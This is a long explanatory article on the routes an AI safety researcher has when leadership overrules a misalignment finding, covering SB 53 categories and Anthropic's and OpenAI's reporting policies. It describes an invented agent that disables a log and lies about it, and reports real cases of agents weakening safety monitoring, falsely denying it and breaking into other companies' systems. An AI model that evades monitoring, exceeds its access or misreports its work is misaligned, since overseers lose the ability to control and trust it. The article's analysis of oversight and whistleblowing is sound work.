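# Escalation routes for AI researchers whose misalignment findings are overruled by leadership

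## What overruling a misalignment finding means, and what an outside judge would have to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some researchers at these companies look for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misalignment finding is evidence of this from the model's behaviour, activity inside its network or the logs of its work.

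Misalignment findings are no longer rare. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists agents that broke out of test environments and infiltrated other companies, and an attempt by agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

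A company's response to a misalignment finding depends largely on its safety framework, the published policy it uses to assess and manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI meets that requirement with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which treats misalignment as one source of "loss of control", the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

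*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California built on the companies' own policies because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Under this approach, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The company therefore still makes the first judgement on a misalignment finding.

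### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting release or development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, are normally told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

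OpenAI concentrates the decision further. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designated deputy makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, so these details may change.

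The standards these people apply leave enough room for judgment that two competent people can disagree about the same evidence. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can also accept the argument that a possibly misaligned model is safe because it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, with no numerical cutoff for what is sufficiently minimal. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a related question in February 2026, when it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

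### An invented case

The following case is invented. A frontier developer is about to release an AI model that carries out long computer tasks by itself, as an agent. A researcher checks 2,000 runs from staff's internal use of the model for one feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that earlier experiments linked to deception. The feature is active in 40 runs, and in 12 of those the model gives a false account of having disabled a log.

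The researcher writes this up and asks for a delay until someone can explain the 12 runs. Leadership reads the report and answers that the feature also fires on fiction, and that the 12 runs show over-persistence. On this reading, the model pursued its task so persistently that it removed an obstacle, and it then reported its work badly. Leadership approves the release.

Nobody disputes the count of 12 runs, which is 0.6 per cent of the total. With a sample of this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. If customers use the model much as staff do, a million runs would produce several thousand false accounts. The dispute is over the cause. Leadership's point about fiction weakens the feature as evidence, because a feature that responds to any made-up statement reveals little about intent. But it doesn't weaken the evidence from the 12 runs, since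 anyone can compare the model's account with the system's records without using the feature. Leadership's other point, over-persistence, explains reasonably well why an agent would disable a log that stood in its way, but it explains the false account less well.

Even if leadership is right that the model was over-persistent, that would not mean the model is aligned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI counted persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the misalignment patterns behind the breach.

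The researcher's argument is also incomplete, because it counts false accounts only in runs where the feature was active. If the model also gave false accounts in 30 per cent of the other 1,960 runs, the feature would not help predict them, though there would then be nearly 600 more false accounts to explain. If it gave none in those runs, the feature would be a valuable warning sign. A reviewer could check those runs, repeat the 12 tasks with the log out of the way, or suppress the feature and see whether the false accounts stop. This would be merits review, which examines whether the finding is correct. Procedural review would establish only that the right people read the report and followed the right steps, which they did in this case.

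Companies already make judgements of this kind. After adding new monitoring to one of its agents, OpenAI replayed earlier misaligned behaviour and classed everything the monitoring still missed as low-severity. In one of these incidents, the model started a coding session with an unnecessary setting that turns off approval checks. In another, it explored other live machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees, "without a good reason to do so". The low-severity label may well be right, but the company assigned it itself.

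### Three situations that look alike

The researcher can't easily tell from a release's approval whether leadership rejected the finding or never saw it. A manager might have cut the 12 runs from a summary to save space, or described them as "some logging anomalies". In that case nobody has rejected the finding, and the researcher needs only a way to get the full report to the people who decide.

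Leadership may instead have seen the finding and disagreed in good faith, as in the invented case. The finding has then been overruled in the plain sense, meaning that the decision-makers know of it and have chosen not to act as its author urged. An inquiry into their conduct would find little, because both sides already have the same facts. Further experiments or someone else's judgement might settle the matter.

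Finally, leadership may have suppressed or misdescribed the finding. For example, the release documents might state that testers found no false accounts, or an executive might have told the researcher to delete the transcripts. Either would be misconduct, which an investigator with access to emails could prove without understanding the technical research.

Real disputes can combine these. Executives might sincerely believe the over-persistence explanation and still falsely tell the board that no researcher had raised a concern. An investigator could correct that statement, but the 12 runs would remain unexplained.

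To tell the situations apart, a researcher has to know what the decision-makers saw. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report assessing its models, and it shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A researcher who finds the 12 runs fairly described in such a document can rule out the innocent explanation that nobody passed them on, and has little basis for alleging concealment.

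### Why whistleblower channels fit honest disagreement badly

Whistleblower systems mostly deal with wrongdoing. Someone alleges that a colleague or employer broke a rule or hid a hazard, an investigator establishes what happened, and the organisation corrects it or punishes those responsible. This process works well enough when leadership suppresses a finding but badly when leadership honestly disagrees with it, and the companies' own policies show why.

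Anthropic runs a channel for staff to report "potential noncompliance with this policy", but the same policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. An executive who reads about the 12 runs, weighs them and approves the release has complied with the policy. OpenAI's channel is somewhat wider, since employees can also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework, but that framework lets leadership accept residual risk. At either company, an investigator could correctly close the researcher's report as unsubstantiated without reading any of the transcripts.

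This gives the researcher a reason to present a technical disagreement as an accusation, because an accusation is what starts an investigation. It also leaves executives who might have agreed to another week of experiments defending their own conduct. A finding of "unsubstantiated" is then easy to misread as a verdict on the science. Some laws, including SB 53, also protect employees who report certain serious dangers, without requiring them to allege a violation. This protection may save the researcher's job, but it does not by itself provide anyone to test the over-persistence explanation.

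### The case for leaving the decision with leadership

Leadership has a reasonable case for being able to overrule findings. Findings can be wrong, and a team that searches thousands of runs for many different features will find some striking patterns by chance. Executives also see evidence from across the company that a single researcher may lack. Someone eventually has to decide, and OpenAI says explicitly that its advisory group cannot "filibuster" a release.

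Appeals would also take a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot assessment of the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The assessment took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ended in a 60-page report on nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. A review of 12 runs would be far smaller, but a company with dozens of open disagreements could not give each one even a tenth of that effort without slowing its releases. Anthropic argues that when one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

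An appeal that automatically halted a release could reduce the number of findings. Williams and Freund recount Anthropic's complaint that its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Managers would be similarly tempted to keep findings from being written down if any written finding could stop a launch.

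Executives also sometimes choose to pause. eWeek (2026) reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests.

These reasons weigh heavily against allowing an appeal for every disagreement. They carry less weight when an error would be severe and hard to reverse, and in those cases the decision-makers' interests matter more. The people who approve a release usually stand to gain from it. Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's new policy fairly favourably, but still wrote that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework" in its public risk reporting. Someone must make the final decision, but that doesn't mean it should be the person who made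 the original one.

### Five tests for an outside judge

An outside judge is a person or body independent of the company that can examine whether the finding is right and affect what the company does. A route leads to such a judge if it meets five conditions:

1. The researcher can start it. A review that begins only at leadership's request is of little use to someone whom leadership has just overruled.
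2. It examines the merits. In the invented case, the reviewer has to ask why the model gave 12 false accounts, and whether over-persistence explains them.
3. The reviewer sees the evidence. This means the transcripts and system logs, and enough access to the model to measure the feature and repeat the tasks. A summary by the people who rejected the finding is not enough.
4. The reviewer is independent of those who overruled the finding, and does not owe them a job, a contract or a seat on the panel.
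5. It can change the decision, by delaying the release, attaching conditions to it or obliging leadership to decide again.

The demand for merits review may be the hardest to meet, because the field lacks agreed standards of proof. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe or halt development. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the auditors' judgements would be unprincipled and controversial. OpenAI is only slightly more hopeful. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

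The objection is weaker for the invented case than for a whole model. Whether over-persistence explains 12 particular runs is a narrow question, and the experiments described above could do much to answer it. Whether a false account in 0.6 per cent of runs is tolerable in a released product depends on how much risk to accept and for what benefit. Expertise in neural networks gives a judge no special authority over that choice, so a judge who is well equipped to answer the first question might have no good claim to decide the second.

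It is also hard to find a judge with both access and independence. The people who can read the logs mostly work for the company, and outsiders generally need its permission or a legal power to see them. Even a serious public incident does not reliably bring in an independent examiner. GovAI notes that California officials placed the Hugging Face breach below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The 12 runs in the invented case harmed nobody outside the company, and nobody outside it will know they happened unless the researcher escalates the finding further.

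## Deciding whether the finding can be reported as a breach or a danger

An overruled researcher can always go on arguing with colleagues. Going further usually means presenting the finding as something that a reporting channel exists to receive, and "leadership has misread the evidence" is rarely on the list. SB 53 recognises four kinds of report:

- the company has broken its own safety framework;
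- it has made a materially false or misleading statement;
- it has failed to report a critical safety incident;
- its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, makes a false statement or fails to report an incident, and California protects any employee who reports a violation of law. A danger can exist even when the company has broken no law, but SB 53 protects only some of the employees who report a danger.

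### A breach of the company's own framework

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company's framework must cover ten subjects. These include how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The company chooses what to commit to in the framework, but the law requires it to keep those commitments.

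A skipped step is therefore much easier to report than a poor judgement. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes an allegation of this kind. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

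Anyone can check whether the tiers exist, but their absence wouldn't show that any of these models was hard to control. OpenAI could presumably fix the omission by publishing the tiers.

### A false or misleading statement

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban also covers statements made outside published documents, apparently including the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the state, normally every three months.

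The ban exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". To qualify, the company must have believed what it said and had decent grounds for it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

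The exemption protects most statements of judgement. A company that weighs the evidence and describes the risk of loss of control as low is probably protected, even if it is wrong. A company that reports finding no false accounts by its model when it has 12 on file is in a much weaker position, if the claim is material to catastrophic risk. Omissions are harder to classify. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or at release, but any summary leaves things out. The company may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

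*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. The attorney general had begun investigating after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A researcher with 12 transcripts and no public incident starts with much less evidence.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

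The remaining categories depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which has several layers. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". By developing, storing, using or deploying a model, the company must risk contributing materially to one of two outcomes: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

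- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form without a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

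These limits oddly exclude a foreseeable risk of exactly 50 deaths. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a model might also threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times without meeting the single-incident rule. LawAI also objects that the definition leaves out cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. That gap matters less for misalignment, where the worry is that a model will do things nobody told it to do.

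### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
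3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the next part of this section sets out.

The company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

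Once a loss of control has happened, one bodily injury is enough to make it reportable. An employee who warns of the same loss of control beforehand, when the company has broken no law, must point to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI criticises the law for this difference, arguing that protecting internal warnings about critical safety incidents could have encouraged companies to prevent them.

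### Deception that subverts monitoring

Deception is the kind of incident that matters most to a misalignment researcher, because nobody has to have been hurt. The Assembly committee's analysis records that amendments limited certain other incidents to those that actually cause harm. For deception, the law instead sets four conditions:

- The model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer.
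- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- It happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exclusion for evaluations is there because companies build tests that tempt models to deceive, and without it they might have to report to the state every test in which a model did. The other conditions are less clear, since SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques" or "subvert". A model that weakens its monitoring to escape notice plainly subverts it. But if a model does so only because the monitoring gets in the way of a coding task, a court would have to decide whether the effect is enough without the aim.

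OpenAI published a real example in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied weakening them to the user. OpenAI said that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

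As in the invented case, over-persistence explains the weakened monitoring better than it explains the false denial. An agent that believed it had permission had no obvious reason to hide what it had done, although models also misreport their work for more ordinary reasons. If the denial was an error, there may have been no deception. If it was deliberate, the next question is whether the agent deceived anyone in order to subvert the monitoring or only after the monitoring had been weakened. A later lie might still count as deception to subvert the monitoring, because it could delay the repair.

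The condition about catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to meet. Weakened monitoring makes later misbehaviour harder to catch, which raises the risk by some amount. But the word "demonstrates" suggests that the episode itself must show a material increase, and an unexplained incident during routine coding may not show one. OpenAI's remark about severity doesn't settle this, since an incident can be milder than others and still meet the legal definition.

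A dispute about why an agent lied can become a legal dispute. If the episode was deception of the kind that SB 53 describes, the company had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, and broke the law if it did not. OpenAI dated one incident to 3 October and said that it discovered the other on 6 October. If OpenAI discovered the earlier incident on the day it happened, the deadlines would have been 18 and 21 October. OpenAI published its account on 20 October, in a series of misalignment reports that it describes as voluntary, but a public post does not replace a report to the state. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI filed one. SB 53 also does not specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when it learns what happened or only when it concludes that the event meets the definition.

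A researcher who thinks an agent's behaviour was deception can report that the company has missed a legal deadline, which any employee may report. An official could not settle that allegation just by checking dates, because the deadline applies only if the technical claim is right. All four conditions must be met, so an official who found no material increase in catastrophic risk could close the matter without deciding why the agent lied.

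### A specific and substantial danger

A researcher can also report that the company is creating "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. This applies even if nothing has gone wrong yet and the model hasn't deceived anyone. Of the grounds for reporting, it most closely fits a researcher who thinks leadership has honestly made a dangerous decision. LawAI considers it an important extension of California law, which previously protected employees only when they reported violations.

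The category also covers more models, because the whistleblower provisions refer to foundation models of any size, while the duty to report incidents applies only to models above SB 53's computing threshold. A warning about danger from a frontier developer's smaller model could therefore be protected even though the model's deception would not be a reportable incident.

The company has no matching duty to tell the state about such a danger. LawAI objects that this leaves the responsibility with a poorly defined group of employees. Those employees must connect the finding to a specific danger that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This is difficult when nobody knows how often a behaviour will recur or what the model will be doing when it does.

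### Who can report, and how sure they must be

SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, reads this as employees involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response. A researcher whose job is to look for deception in a model's logs fits that description well, but an engineer who comes across the same logs while fixing a billing system might not.

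LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to settle the boundary. A broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, because the whistleblower provisions count stolen weights as a critical safety incident even when the theft causes only property loss. The company's duty to report a theft applies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A narrow reading could cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk.

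Contractors are in a worse position. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but that protection was removed, and the Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the omission matters. Outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation either. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, and Greenberg Traurig cites California's broad definitions of employment when it advises developers to check their contractors' practices too. But a contractor would have to argue for employee status after taking the risk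 of reporting.

The codified provision, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), also sets two standards of belief for covered employees. To use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires at large developers, an employee must believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a violation. To be protected against retaliation, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Good faith means that the employee honestly believes it. Reasonable cause also requires facts that would lead a sensible person in the same position to the same belief.

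LawAI points out that an employee could honestly believe in a danger, properly use the internal channel and then lose their anonymity, yet have no claim for retaliation under SB 53 if the facts did not amount to reasonable cause. Reasonable cause is still a fairly lenient standard, because an employee who turns out to be wrong can be protected. In a dispute over a public statement, for example, the law would protect a researcher who had reasonable cause to think the statement false, without penalising a company that had made it reasonably and in good faith.

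### The argument over the threshold

LawAI mainly objects that employees cannot easily tell whether a risk is large enough to report. It calls the threshold unprecedented and fears that the uncertainty will deter them from reporting. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers dangers of significant harm to even one person.

Still, there are good reasons for a high bar. An employee who reports a danger without a violation is passing on confidential information about lawful activity, and a low bar would make that routine. A duty to report every false account would also flood the state with about 6,000 reports, most of them trivial, for every million runs of the invented model. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. It also describes a wider dilemma, in which early rules may entrench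 policies that don't work, while late ones may leave the public exposed. The politics also favoured restraint. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill, before signing SB 53, which the Assembly committee's analysis described as "very light-touch".

The breach of Hugging Face, which California officials placed below the reporting threshold, has strengthened the critics' case. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, Scott Wiener, now calls the narrower approach a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The breach was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents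 may not be.

The argument that a low threshold would produce too many reports is strongest for reports that companies must file. It is much weaker for employees, who risk their careers by speaking up and are unlikely to do so over trivial errors. California could keep a high threshold for mandatory company reports and still protect a safety researcher who warns of 40 deaths.

### Sorting the invented case

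As it stands, the invented case of 12 false accounts about a disabled log fits none of the four categories comfortably.

| Category | The case as it stands | A fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the framework | No. Leadership weighed the report, as its policy allows. | The framework promises a review of internal-use logs before every release, and nobody did one. |
| False or misleading statement | No. The company has made no statement about the runs. | The release documents claim that testers found no false accounts. |
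| Unreported critical safety incident | Probably not. Nothing links the runs to a catastrophic risk. | The model lied to keep safety monitoring switched off, and used the gap to reach systems where it could do enormous damage. |
| Specific and substantial danger | Probably not. The likely harm is small or spread out. | The company is about to give the agent control of a system where one escape from supervision could injure more than 50 people. |

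Whether disabling the log subverted the developer's controls depends on what the log was for. Disabling a log of routine program output hardly counts, but if the security team used the log to watch the agent, the second condition for deception might be met. The researcher could then compare what the model says about disabling each kind of log. If it admits to disabling routine logs but lies about disabling the ones that security staff read, its behavior would be difficult to explain by over-persistence alone.

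Repeating the 12 tasks could provide that evidence, although the new runs would not themselves be reportable if the researcher designed them to draw out deception. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply to the original runs because they happened during ordinary staff use.

Suppose the evidence did meet all four conditions, and the company discovered the incident on 1 March, when it received the researcher's report. Leadership rejects the report on 10 March. If the company has filed nothing with the state by the end of 16 March, the researcher can allege a violation of law, and so can a colleague outside the safety team who has reasonable cause to believe that one occurred.

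The danger category is harder to reach by adding up small harms. If each of those 6,000 false accounts cost a customer $200,000, the total would be $1.2 billion, but it would come from thousands of separate incidents, none of them close to the threshold. A single run in which the agent evaded control and wrecked a payment network could exceed it. To have reasonable cause to believe in that danger, the researcher would need some evidence that the agent might do this and would have the access to do it. Twelve false reports about a log show that the agent's reports are unreliable, which is far from showing that it might wreck a payment network or would have the access to do so.

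A false sentence in the release documents would be far easier to prove. The researcher could compare it with the 12 transcripts, and nobody would need to determine what the model was trying to do. But the company could correct the sentence, keep over-persistence as its explanation, and release the model the same day.

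## Filing a report inside the company

An overruled researcher usually turns next to the company's reporting channel, which keeps confidential material inside the company. OpenAI accepts any good-faith safety concern through its channel. Anthropic's published procedure covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). California also sets a minimum standard that both companies must meet.

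### California's minimum

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The company must update the person who filed the report every month on its investigation and response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, lists the same duty in an Illinois law, SB 315. SB 53 also requires the company to share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses.

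These rules mostly govern who hears about a report. They don't specify who must investigate it, how much that person must know about neural networks, when the investigation must end or whether the reporter can appeal. A company could send a researcher three monthly updates and close the case without repeating any experiments, and still comply with SB 53.

Quarterly sharing brings the report to directors who might otherwise never hear of it, but often too late to affect a release. Suppose leadership rejects the finding on 10 March, the researcher reports it on 11 March and the company releases the model on 24 March. The first monthly update would be due around 11 April, and the directors might not see the report until June. Neither OpenAI's reporting policy nor Anthropic's RSP requires the company to hold a release while a report is open.

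### Anthropic's noncompliance procedure

Anthropic published its *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* in December 2025. In March 2026 it posted an update, which Anthropic said had expanded the reporting channels and created a way to make informal inquiries. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports insiders at AI companies, described the original version in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A report can pass through five stages:

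1. **Informal inquiry.** An employee who is unsure whether something breaches the RSP can ask. This does not start an investigation.
2. **Formal report.** The employee reports by email, or anonymously through a hotline that runs on software from an outside company, NAVEX. Investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter.
3. **Triage.** The recipient decides whether the report describes possible noncompliance or belongs in another channel.
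4. **Investigation.** Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, to document the report and its findings, and to take proportionate corrective action if it substantiates the report.
5. **Board updates.** The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not Anthropic substantiated them. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

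AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only the RSP. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers violations of law, company policies and its standards, but it has not published that policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. The forum may suit an honest disagreement better, because the researcher can post there without accusing anyone. But the RSP's promises to investigate, document and inform the board apply only to noncompliance reports.

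Someone who reports noncompliance may not have a legal right to monthly updates either. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and says it will use separate documents for legal requirements that differ from or go beyond it, so a breach of the RSP need not violate SB 53. The RSP sets no deadline for an investigation beyond "promptly", and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points on whether it acknowledges reports within seven days or gives feedback within three months.

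The procedure works best for breaches that an investigator can check. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed several, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An investigator could confirm the delay from a calendar and the missing techniques from the test records, but could not learn in either way why a model gave a false account of disabling a log.

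About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic investigated a researcher's report and told the board about it, but would have no reason to ask whether the researcher was right.

### When the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer

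The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves development and release decisions, interprets the RSP, and receives and addresses reports that the company has broken it. When AIWI described the policy in December 2025, reports went to the RSO by default. In the invented case, an RSO who had approved the release could therefore also read the complaint about it and decide whether the RSP allowed the release.

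Sending reports to the RSO is practical because the RSO knows the policy well and has the authority to correct a missed step quickly. It works badly when a report disputes a judgement the RSO has already made. The RSP partly addresses this by requiring that staff have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. But that executive may still have to ask the RSO what the policy means.

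The rules for reports about the RSO differ between documents. According to AIWI, the December 2025 version of the noncompliance policy sends these reports to Anthropic's president. Section 4 of the RSP version that took effect in July 2026 requires at least one recipient to be a board member. A president who was also a director would satisfy both rules but still be a senior executive working alongside the people who made the decision. The RSP does not require an outside director, who would be more independent.

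The scope of the board rule is also unclear. It applies when a report concerns "the conduct of the RSO". An allegation that the RSO hid the 12 runs would plainly qualify, but a complaint that the RSO weighed them badly might not, and could then go back to the RSO. A researcher can reduce this risk by addressing the report to another recipient and stating that it concerns a decision the RSO made.

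The RSP doesn't specify whether a board member who receives the report investigates it or only gets a copy. It also has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the current RSP took effect, but a rule about one officer would still not provide a channel for complaints about all senior executives.

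### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently, but employees can raise either through the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team manages the hotline and oversees the review of reports.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Violations of law or company policy, including intentional violations of AI policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, including noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
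| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people make the decision, with sufficient information? |
| Method | An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved | Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
| Timing | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, absent extenuating circumstances, gives an update within 30 days | No stated deadline |
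| Possible results | Disciplinary action or changes to policies | A conclusion that the appropriate people were involved in the decision, or escalation to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The safety track has advantages for a researcher who thinks leadership made an honest mistake. The researcher doesn't have to accuse anyone, and a report counts as made in good faith if the researcher reasonably believes the concern "needs to be further addressed". OpenAI says it handles these concerns differently because evaluating them can require a lot of context, so people can often resolve them best in ordinary research and launch discussions. That reason is sensible, since an investigator used to fraud or harassment cases would probably add little to a debate about over-persistence.

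Compliance's main question is narrower than the researcher's, because the right people can read all the relevant evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI invites employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. Sound reasoning is close to what the researcher disputes, but it is not part of the stated goal of Compliance's review. OpenAI warns that good-faith disagreements may prevent it from resolving every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction.

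The requirement of "sufficient information" gives the researcher stronger grounds. To decide whether leadership knew enough, Compliance and its experts may have to ask what a missing experiment would have shown, which comes close to reviewing the merits of leadership's decision. But they could also read the requirement narrowly and conclude that leadership had enough information because it had the researcher's report.

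The track a report takes can depend on intent. If a team forgets a test that the Preparedness Framework requires, the omission is a safety concern, but if the team skips the test knowingly, it may be misconduct. The person reporting it often knows only that the test is missing, and would need an investigation to find out why.

A violation of law counts as misconduct even if no one intended it. A researcher who can show a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for SB 53, therefore has a stronger claim to a formal investigation than one who can cite only the Preparedness Framework.

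### How outside groups rate OpenAI's policy

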